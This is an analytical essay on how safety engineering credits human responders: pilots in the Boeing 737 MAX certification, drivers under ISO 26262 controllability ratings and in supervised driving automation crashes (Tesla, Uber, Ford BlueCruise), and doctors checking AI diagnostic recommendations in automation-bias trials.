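The best evidence for Boeing's assumption is the Lion Air flight that landed safely before the crash. Its crew faced the same sensor fault, stick shaker warning and instrument disagreement as the crew who died on the next flight. They noticed that the aircraft kept trimming itself nose-down, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and flew the rest of the way on manual trim.

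The crew that succeeded did not meet Boeing's timetable, because they recognised the runaway only after several stabiliser movements. Each time they re-trimmed fully, they gave themselves more time to think. The time available on these flights therefore depended on how well the crew corrected each movement, rather than being a fixed number of seconds. The crew of flight 302 had less time because their first correction was only partial.

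Four weeks after the first crash, a Boeing official told American Airlines' pilots that the MCAS function and the trained pilot were both "part of the system", and on this basis he denied that MCAS had a single point of failure. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, similarly told the committee's staff that the flight deck's design philosophy was based on pilots intervening.

But the pilots were not an independent back-up, because the failed sensor misled them too. The Lion Air pilots also hadn't known that the system was on the aircraft, as one of the union's officials complained at the meeting.

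Boeing and the FAA reviewed the certification after the first crash and found no breach of the regulations. Boeing acknowledged in its review that it had identified false angle-of-attack readings as a possible failure but had not analysed them, on the basis of "engineering judgment". If Boeing was right that this complied with the rules, a manufacturer could claim credit for pilots' responses without analysing the failure they would face. According to CBS News, Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about pilot response time were wrong.

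None of this establishes how well the pilots performed. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the board's report addressed the gap between the assumptions and the crews' experience and did not analyse the pilots' actions. The report acknowledges that training, operation and previous experience can affect how pilots respond. A better-prepared crew might have saved either aircraft, as the crew on the earlier Lion Air flight did, but certification has to be valid for the crews who will actually fly the aircraft.

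### Changes to certification

In September 2019 the NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations and asked for a reply within 90 days. They fall into four parts:

- Where a manufacturer has assumed an immediate and correct response, it should consider every alert that might accompany the failure, and change the design, procedures or training if necessary. A-19-10 applies this to the MAX and A-19-11 to all other US-certified transport aircraft.
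- The FAA should tell other countries' regulators about the problem (A-19-12).
- The FAA should develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots (A-19-13), then write them into its rules and re-examine the assumptions it already permits (A-19-14).
- It should set standards for systems that help pilots see which failure matters most (A-19-15), then require aircraft to have them (A-19-16).

The problem behind the last two is older than the MAX. In 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic after its airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators concluded that the crew could not quickly diagnose the problem from the series of failure messages on the display.

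Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. The FAA cites section 115 of the act as the reason its 2024 guidance emphasises that manufacturers should document certain failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. A manufacturer that relies on a crew's action should now verify that the aircraft gives the indications the crew needs, that the crew will recognise them, and that it can reasonably be expected to complete the action in time.

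The manufacturer should also consider what would happen if the crew responded late, wrongly or not at all. The FAA still lets manufacturers credit a crew's response with reducing the severity of a failure, but says that this response should not replace appropriate system design. Its examples of common causes include the failure of a sensor that supplies several systems. An engineer who followed this advice on the MAX would have had to ask what else a bad angle-of-attack reading would do in the cockpit.

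Much still depends on the manufacturer's judgement. The guidance is voluntary, though a manufacturer that doesn't follow it must show by some other means that it meets the regulation. Specialists, including pilots and human-factors experts, review the expected response, and the FAA says only that complex situations "may need" confirmation by simulator or flight tests. If the manufacturer considers the indications recognisable and the workload acceptable, the analysis can assume that the crew's action succeeds, which in effect gives the crew a failure probability of zero. Boeing had made a similar judgement when it considered unintended stabilizer movement easy to recognise.

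The NTSB quoted a 2002 joint FAA and industry study that found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design and considered the existing qualitative methods unsatisfactory. The board thought it likely that more rigorous, validated methods had become available by 2019. In 2024 the FAA still judged that manufacturers could not feasibly quantify crew errors. That caution is understandable, because the nuclear analysts' predictions for the same reactor crews differed widely.

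Response times are easier to measure than error probabilities, but in its guidance on credit for crew action, the FAA merely asks manufacturers to consider response times. The relevant paragraph gives neither the old four-second figure nor a new one.

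## Driver controllability ratings and supervised driving automation

Aircraft manufacturers don't have to state how often a crew may fail to respond to a fault. Carmakers come closer to doing so, because they sort drivers' responses into classes with percentages attached. The classes come from ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers take each malfunction that could hurt someone, such as a steering motor that pulls the car out of its lane, and rate it in three ways:

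- Severity (S0 to S3) is how badly it could injure people. S3 covers injuries that they may not survive.
- Exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Fast driving on a divided highway takes up more than 10% of operating time, so it rates E4.
- Controllability (C0 to C3) is the share of drivers or other people at risk who could avoid the harm.

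| Class | Name in the standard | Share who can avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

Together the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously the carmaker has to develop and test the system. The levels run from A, the mildest, to D. Below A, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018), an analysis for the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, reproduces the standard's full table. These are the levels for S3, the worst injuries:

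| Controllability | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| C3 | A | B | C | D |

The table assigns the ASIL by the sum of the severity, exposure and controllability digits. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A one-class change in controllability therefore changes the requirement as much as a one-class change in severity. For the most severe and most frequent case, S3 and E4, a change from C3 to C1 lowers the requirement from ASIL D to ASIL B.

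At ASIL D, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one in 100 million operating hours. At ASIL B it is one in 10 million. A fleet of a million cars that each run for 300 hours a year could have 3 such failures a year at D and 30 at B. If the C1 rating is right, drivers deal with at least 99% of the 30, which leaves 0.3 harmful events a year. If only 70% of drivers can cope, 9 are left, three times as many as ASIL D hardware would cause with no help from the driver at all. (Hardware failure rates are only part of an ASIL. Many of its requirements concern how people design, review and test software, and nobody can convert those into a rate.)

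### How many drivers a test needs

To find out whether 90% of drivers can control a malfunction, an engineer can put ordinary drivers in a test car, cause the malfunction and count how many cope. If the true share is exactly 90%, the chance that all of n drivers succeed is 0.9 multiplied by itself n times. For 95% confidence, the engineer needs enough drivers to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = log 0.05 ÷ log 0.9 ≈ 28.4

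A test with no failures needs 29 drivers to support a claim of 90% and 299 to support a claim of 99%. If the test plan allows one failure, these numbers rise to 46 and 473.

A good system can also fail these tests by bad luck:

| True share of drivers who can control the malfunction | Chance of passing with 29 drivers | Chance of passing with 299 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | Almost none |
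| 95% | 23% | Almost none |
| 99% | 75% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 74% |

A system that 99% of drivers can control belongs in C1, but it fails the easier C2 test about one time in four. A system has a reasonable chance of passing the C1 test only if about 999 in 1,000 drivers can control it. The company would have to repeat the test with new drivers whenever it changed the system's specification, because drivers who had already experienced the malfunction would expect it.

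A European code of practice for driver assistance systems treats a C1 test of this kind as too much effort. For C2 it accepts a test of 20 drivers with no failures, which supports a claim of only about 86% controllability, below the 90% minimum for C2. Engineers therefore commonly rely on expert judgement to decide between C1 and C2, a choice that changes the ASIL by one level. The University of York's *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020) describes the ratings as "subjective assessments".

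When a company rates a malfunction C1, it claims that fewer than one driver in a hundred will fail to control it, usually without having observed a hundred drivers. The experts behind the rating may still be right, since they may know a great deal about how similar faults have turned out.

Ellims and Monkhouse, in *Agonising over ASILs*, complain that the standard provides example tables when engineers need a method, and that it gives little help with building the evidence for a rating. They also warn against "salami slicing", in which engineers divide driving into ever narrower situations until each one is rare. For example, fast motorway driving is E4, but doing it at night, in heavy rain, behind a lorry might be E2. Lowering exposure by two classes reduces ASIL D to B, as does lowering controllability by two classes.

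### A response that drivers make by reflex

Ellims and Monkhouse cared about controllability because they were developing an electric motor that sits inside a car's wheel. If one of these motors produces the wrong torque, the car starts to turn and the driver has to steer against it.

Drivers are good at correcting steering faults. Earlier studies found that they begin to correct an unexpected turn in about 0.2 seconds, too quickly for conscious thought, much as they do when a gust of wind hits the car. In 89 trial runs with deliberate motor faults, Ellims and Monkhouse found reaction times consistent with a reflex of less than half a second. They could also compare the torque error their motor might produce with published limits on how fast a car may turn before drivers find it intolerable.

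Emergency braking is much less consistent. The same paper cites reaction times from 0.32 seconds to more than 4 seconds, and describes some drivers pressing the brake pedal too gently and others letting go of it. Few people have a learned reflex for an emergency they have never experienced.

The steering correction seems to me one of the best cases for crediting a driver, provided the driver's hands are on the wheel. The driver feels the fault directly and doesn't have to work out its cause or choose between procedures, so very little of the response sequence can go wrong.

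### Ratings made for someone who is driving

In *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) consider a company that fits self-driving equipment to an ordinary car. The carmaker has already rated the car's brakes, steering and lights assuming that a competent person is driving, so it may have built some of them to a lower ASIL. Once the computer drives, it has to do whatever the carmaker expected of that person.

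Carmakers expect drivers to cope with many kinds of emergency. Drivers are expected to press hard on the brake pedal when the power assistance fails, hold the car straight after a tyre bursts, and find a way to the roadside when debris has smashed the windscreen. If the headlights fail at speed, they are expected to stop by whatever light there is. The developer of the self-driving equipment may never see the carmaker's analysis, and so may not know which of these skills the computer needs.

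Koopman and colleagues recommend obtaining or reconstructing the original assumptions. If neither is possible, the developer should analyse what happens when each component fails, and treat as realistic any defects that have occurred in similar production cars. Their examples include unintended acceleration and a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's actual direction. They concede that the developer may still struggle to decide whether the rest of the car will deal with the worst malfunctions unaided.

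A milder version of the problem arises when the driver is still in the seat but has little to do. A brake fault might be rated C1 if the driver has a foot near the pedal and C3 if the driver is reading a message. At S3 and E4, that changes the rating for the same fault from ASIL B to ASIL D. Monkhouse, in a thesis on automated driving, identifies a need to re-examine controllability when the driver and the car share control.

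Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. In NHTSA's lane-centring analysis, the analysts rated malfunctions twice for cars that the driver is supposed to supervise, once for an engaged driver and once for a driver who has stopped paying attention. They reasoned that some drivers would foreseeably misuse the system.

| Malfunction | Engaged driver | Disengaged driver |
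|---|---|---|
| Steers too little, and the car leaves its lane | B | D |
| Steers too much, and the car leaves its lane | D | D |
| Switches off without warning | B | D |
| Confused handover between car and driver | B | D |
| Interferes with other vehicle systems | B | D |

Research left the analysts with little certainty about how quickly disengaged drivers respond. One study of lane-departure warnings found that these drivers steered about 0.7 seconds after a sound or vibration, while other studies suggested that people need around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road.

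Too much steering gets a D in both columns because the analysts assumed no limit on how hard the system could turn the wheel. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* that carmakers avoid this for supervised systems by fitting a simple limiter, built to ASIL D, that stops the system from steering harder than a driver can resist. The weaker errors that remain can then be rated C1, which usually lowers the requirement to ordinary quality management.

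As an illustration, the paper suggests that one lane-keeping failure every 1,000 hours might then be acceptable. If 99% of drivers corrected these failures, one would go uncorrected every 100,000 hours, but if a quarter of drivers failed to respond, it would be one every 4,000 hours. The limiter makes the correction physically manageable, but the driver still has to be paying attention to make it.

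### Supervising and taking over

Engineers classify driving automation using a scale of levels published by the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly, notice problems, and step in without being prompted. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when an alarm prompts them to.

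UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which the driver must supervise. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged and issue escalating warnings if not, and manufacturers must not mislead customers about what the system can do. A separate regulation, UN Regulation 157, has been in force since January 2021 and covers Level 3 automated lane keeping. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind these regulations and leaves manufacturers to certify their own vehicles.

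Under Regulation 157, the car keeps driving after it issues a transition demand. If the driver doesn't take over, the car may begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop with the hazard lights on, but normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. A severe failure can justify starting the manoeuvre sooner. In the meantime, the car also has to deal with any imminent collision itself.

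Ten seconds is well above the average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds in pooled experiments, though some drivers in unhurried handovers took more than 20. If the driver responds too slowly at Level 3, the car slows to a stop, whereas at Level 2 the slow driver may be the last safeguard. Stopping can still be dangerous, since a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it, but it is better than having no plan for a late response.

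Driving automation that does not rely on an attentive driver needs more reliable equipment. BMW's first Level 3 system works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling and colleagues, who describe its safety framework, write that the separation into a simple limiter and an attentive driver no longer works at this level. The sensors and software have to recognise dangerous situations and react to them on their own.

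Their simplified example has three sensors of different kinds, any two of which can trigger braking for a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1 in 90,000. Supporting the same figure by testing the complete car as a single unit would take about 100,000 successful stops. This reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently, as it does for an alarm and a trip in a process plant, and fog might cause more than one sensor to miss a pedestrian.

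ISO 26262 has another limitation for both kinds of system. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the edition now marked for revision, covers hazards from malfunctioning equipment but does not address how well working equipment performs. A camera that works as designed can still fail to recognise a parked lorry, and the driver then faces the same hazard as if the camera had malfunctioned. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases.

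### Looking at the hazard and not responding

Supervision can fail even when the driver is watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) tested this on a track with highly reliable automation that drivers had to supervise. After about 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary object, a dummy car or a garbage bag, that the participant's car did not brake for.

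Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it. They crashed even though the researchers had told them about the system's limitations and their own responsibility. The researchers concluded that the drivers had expected the car to deal with the object. In terms of the response sequence, these drivers had noticed the hazard but failed to recognise that they needed to act, or decided too late.

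If 90% of drivers could control this situation, about 8 of the 76 would have crashed, so the result points clearly to C3. The test may overstate the crash rate, because people on a test track may trust the researchers to keep them safe and may react less urgently to a garbage bag than to a lorry. But it may also understate the rate, because participants had only half an hour to learn to trust the car, less than people who drive one every day.

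In the experiment, 55 drivers (72%) did avoid the object. That helps, but it is well below the 99% that a C1 rating implies.

### Tesla's Autopilot

In August 2021 NHTSA opened a defect investigation into Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, after a series of collisions with stationary emergency vehicles. At the time the system monitored driver attention mainly by detecting slight turns of the steering wheel by the driver. The agency closed the investigation in April 2024. It had found 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force, and at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part.

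The agency concluded that Tesla's checks on driver engagement were too weak for such a permissive system. Tesla disagreed with the analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled more than two million cars in the United States and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings and further controls. In April 2024 the agency opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars had continued to crash. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it.

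In these 211 cases, drivers crashed even though an attentive driver would have had enough time to respond. A rating based on how long an attentive driver needs would have counted all of these situations as controllable. Like other crash records, these cases do not provide a failure rate.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

Uber relied more deliberately on a person as a safeguard. In March 2018 one of its automated test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the collision.

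In its 2019 report, the NTSB found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but had never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving. It had also programmed the system to delay hard braking by one second so that false detections would not trigger it. Both decisions made the operator more important, but Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one and seldom reviewed the recordings that could have shown what operators were doing.

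*The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality* argues that any case for running Uber's test car on public roads "hinged on a human driver" able to intervene. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight and its failure to address automation complacency as contributing factors. In 2019, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

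### Ford's BlueCruise

Six years later, two production cars that relied on their drivers in a similar way crashed. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) covers the collisions, which happened in San Antonio, Texas, and Philadelphia in February and March 2024. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. Each Ford hit a stationary car at night at more than 70 mph, with no recorded braking or steering by the driver or the Ford itself. One person died in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia.

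The car's cruise control is designed not to slow down for stationary vehicles above 65 mph. Ford told the investigators that at long range the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and that sudden braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Hands-free BlueCruise works at up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph only the collision warning, the automatic emergency braking and the driver are left to deal with a stopped car.

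Ford's representatives also said that current emergency braking systems using radar and a camera would not have enough confidence to brake for a stationary car at high speed in the dark. In Philadelphia, the combined sensors detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, when the Ford was about 13 metres away, but did not classify it as a threat. The system requested a warning within the last 0.2 seconds, too late for the driver to respond. Drivers could also switch off emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise.

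The driver was therefore almost the only safeguard against this hazard, and could not easily have known this. The owner's manual contained general warnings about the cruise control, but did not mention that above 65 mph it would not slow for stationary vehicles. A driver who had seen the car stop smoothly behind queues at lower speeds had good reason to expect it to do the same on the highway.

Drivers could sometimes avoid these stopped cars. In both places, the car directly ahead of the Ford swerved around them and revealed them, as the car ahead did in the test-track experiment. In Philadelphia, the driver who swerved then lost control and hit the barriers.

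The NTSB attributed both crashes primarily to the Ford drivers. The San Antonio driver was probably distracted by the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was probably using a phone, and was going 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The board also found that both drivers had relied too much on the automation, and that the San Antonio crash happened partly because Ford's system could not detect the stopped car. In the Philadelphia case, it criticised Ford for letting the system run so far above the speed limit.

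A controllability rating under ISO 26262 would not have covered the Philadelphia driver, because engineers may assume when rating controllability that the driver is fit to drive. That assumption is defensible for a steering fault, which can happen to any driver at any time, but harder to defend for hands-free automation, which may make it easier for an unfit driver to stay on the road.

### What driver monitoring can detect

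In NHTSA's lane-centring analysis, a supervised system gets the milder ratings only if its design ensures that the driver stays engaged. The credit for the driver therefore depends on driver monitoring, and a carmaker that relies on that monitoring needs to show that it works.

Cars monitor driver attention in two main ways. A sensor in the steering column can detect small movements of the wheel, which show that someone has a hand on it. In BlueCruise's hands-required mode, the first warning comes after 15 seconds without such movement, and at 70 mph the car covers about 470 metres in that time. A camera facing the driver can track the eyes and head, which indicate attention more directly. Neither method can detect whether the driver has understood that the car is not going to brake.

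One weakness of BlueCruise's camera, according to the NTSB, was that each brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction warning. Suppose a car warns the driver after five seconds of looking away, and half a second of looking up resets the timer. A driver who repeatedly looks down for 4.5 seconds and up for 0.5 spends 90% of the journey looking away and never gets a warning. At 75 mph, the car travels 150 metres during each look down.

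The camera also could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it. This would have allowed the Philadelphia driver to use her phone without setting off an alert.

Monitoring equipment can also fail. NHTSA's appendices list potential causes of a confused handover, including a monitor that always reports an attentive driver, one that checks too rarely, and alerts that are too quiet to notice. Many Level 2 systems switch off if the driver stays disengaged, but this is risky because it hands the steering to a driver who isn't paying attention, and for a while nobody may be steering.

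Manufacturers can fairly argue that monitoring does some good. The reminders in the test-track experiment kept people's eyes on the road, and drivers who look at the road are surely better able to respond. According to Newsday, Ford says that BlueCruise isn't fully autonomous and that it monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention. Ford also has a point about false braking, because a car that stops for every bridge would cause crashes and lead drivers to turn the system off.

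Tesla's published crash figures tell us little about whether supervised automation makes driving safer overall. They show cars using Autopilot travelling further between crashes than cars that aren't using it, but people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes per mile are lower for everyone.

A 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, adjusting for differences such as headlights. The Level 2 systems did not lower crash rates. According to the NTSB's summary, the study does not show that they raised crash rates either, and the cars dated from 2013 to 2019, before driver-monitoring cameras became common. There is good evidence that collision warnings and automatic emergency braking do reduce crashes.

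The NTSB wants federal requirements for driver monitoring, and wants Ford to detect repeated short distractions and phones in the driver's line of sight. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. It sent its recommendations to the US Transportation Secretary in April 2026, but cannot impose them. WardsAuto reports that NHTSA's defects office has opened its own investigation. At the end of March 2026, the Philadelphia driver was still awaiting trial on charges that included homicide while driving under the influence.

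From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new light vehicles in the United States to brake automatically to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, in daylight and darkness, and to at least begin braking at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph, as in the San Antonio crash, would hit at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. Based on the injury data it used, this would reduce the chance of a serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%, whether or not the driver looks up.

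## How well people catch errors in AI recommendations

An AI system can write a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one, so a doctor who reads it may notice nothing amiss. This makes checking AI recommendations different from supervising a car or a plant, where people watch for a departure from normal, such as a stopped car that a driver can see by looking up in time. People who check recommendations have to judge each output in turn, and often they can only find out whether it is right by doing the work again.

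The recommendation is already on the screen and rejecting it may take one click, so the main difficulty is recognising when it is wrong. People defer more to AI as its output gets harder to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Thorough checking can also take up most of the time the AI saves. If a doctor needs 20 minutes to write a report and 15 minutes to verify one that the AI drafted in a minute, the AI saves only four minutes.

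### Following wrong advice and missing what the system missed

Automation bias includes errors of commission and errors of omission, a distinction that *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies to clinical work. An error of commission is following wrong advice despite contradictory information, and an error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a doctor makes an error of commission by ordering a biopsy because software marked a harmless shadow on an X-ray as a tumour, and an error of omission by overlooking a real tumour that the software did not mark.

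In a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that it failed to report, and followed its wrong recommendations even when correct instrument readings contradicted them. People without the aid did better at the monitoring task.

The distinction between errors of commission and errors of omission matters when a company decides what its reviewers will see. Suppose software flags 100 of 10,000 benefit claims as suspicious and officials review only those 100. They can clear a claimant whom the software wrongly suspected, but they can't catch any errors among the 9,900 claims they never see. Most recent trials show people a wrong recommendation and count how many follow it, which measures errors of commission but leaves errors of omission largely untested.

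### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so experience helped but did not come close to solving the problem. The product was simulated, and a hospital would probably not keep a real one that was wrong 30% of the time.

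*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had received 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI, and they could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a large language model. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

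Physicians who were given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If that average covers all six cases and the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the three flawed cases was about 28 points. Some physicians may never have seen the errors, since only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

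Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, included that comparison and left the AI's own errors in place. They asked 46 physicians, nearly all practising dermatologists or trainees, 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an assistant's answer with its cited sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 physicians improving and only one getting worse.

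The published counts also make it possible to separate the decisions by whether the assistant was right.

| Assistant's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

The assistant improved the physicians' overall accuracy but made them less accurate on the questions it got wrong. They ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where it had failed. As a safeguard against the assistant's errors, they had a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.66. This is a risk reduction factor of 1.5, compared with the 10 typically credited to a plant operator.

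Before they saw any advice, the physicians were 52% accurate on these questions, compared with 71% overall. Questions that are hard for the assistant seem to be hard for doctors too. An engineer who multiplied the doctors' overall error rate by the assistant's would be treating the errors as independent, but difficulty is a common cause of both. In 44 decisions, the physician and the assistant were both wrong at the start, and none ended with a right answer.

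### Trials with fewer harmful errors

Pathologists did better in a trial in which they read lung samples with and without AI. According to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those it made the pathologist less accurate. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have misread some of those samples without AI too. With AI, accuracy improved more often than it declined, and harm from wrong predictions was rare, largely because the AI made few of them.

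Doctors may also copy AI less in a real clinic than in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialists had help from a chatbot. Their clinical notes were almost indistinguishable from those of specialists without it, which is evidence that they didn't copy it wholesale. But the notes would also look the same if the specialists had ignored the chatbot, so we can infer little from the comparison about how well they caught its errors.

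Few trials have tested how well public officials catch AI errors. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a field experiment in which people used AI to find information in complex documents and to analyse data. The effect on their performance varied with the task, but the experiment measured the tool's value more than people's ability to catch its mistakes. *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, includes an interviewee's account of a social worker who read an AI summary of an assessment and found that it described something completely different. The error might have led to the wrong care plan if left uncorrected, and nobody knows how many such summaries go through unread.

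### When the AI is more accurate than its checker

By the counts in the table, the assistant was right in 87.5% of decisions and the physicians who used it were right in 82.6%. The physicians corrected 31 of its wrong answers, but their final answer was wrong in 67 decisions where the assistant had been right. An August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, summarised in Medical Economics, generalises from results like these, arguing that where AI is consistently better than people working alone, it is also better than people and AI working together.

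That argument is about averages, and a hospital might still accept 67 unnecessary corrections to prevent 31 dangerous mistakes if the corrections only led to an extra test. A safety case depends on which errors the person removes, which ones they add, and how much harm each does. The dermatology study can't settle this because it scored every wrong answer equally.

### Explanations and citations

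Showing people an AI's reasoning ought to help them tell wrong answers from right ones. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and images. A control group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's output as a plain diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in.

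| What radiologists saw | Accuracy gain over no AI (points) | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 5.0 | 90% | 31% |
| List of five | 2.5 | 88% | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 91% | 30% |

(The last two columns cover cases where the explanation was as right or as wrong as the diagnosis. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.)

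Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. The table supports this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis almost equally often with step-by-step reasoning and with a plain answer. Part of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain answer. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

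The list did badly at reminding doctors of alternatives, which it might have been expected to do well. The researchers suggest that doctors take the five named diagnoses as a complete set and stop thinking of others. If so, the list encourages errors of omission as well as commission, since the right diagnosis was missing from it in 20% of cases.

Other results are mostly discouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a study of nearly 800 people who used AI to assess skin conditions. Explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Experienced primary care physicians' accuracy stayed steady, apparently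 because they could compare the explanation with what they already knew. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians.

Even specialists can misjudge citations, so checking them can miss an error when a source looks relevant. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians whether the cited sources supported the assistant's answer. When a physician had the right answer and the assistant had a wrong one, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions if the citations didn't seem to support the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who were already wavering may have been readier to see support. Trusting the citations was generally reasonable, because the assistant was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found support and 65.8% when they didn't.

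### Confidence scores and second opinions

A confidence score could direct a doctor's attention to the answers that most need checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. It had the same basic design as the earlier trial in Pakistan, with six cases, three of which had deliberate errors in ChatGPT's recommendation. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

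This is one of the better results for any aid, although the trial tested the two cues together and can't show which one worked. The result may also overstate how well the traffic light works, because the researchers inserted the errors and there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. When a model makes its own mistake on a difficult case, other models may well make it too, and the light would then be green.

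The same problem of independence applies to second reviewers. If two doctors each miss 60% of an AI's errors, and their misses are independent, 36% of the errors get past both. But if the same plausible citation persuades them both, the second doctor catches almost none of the errors the first missed.

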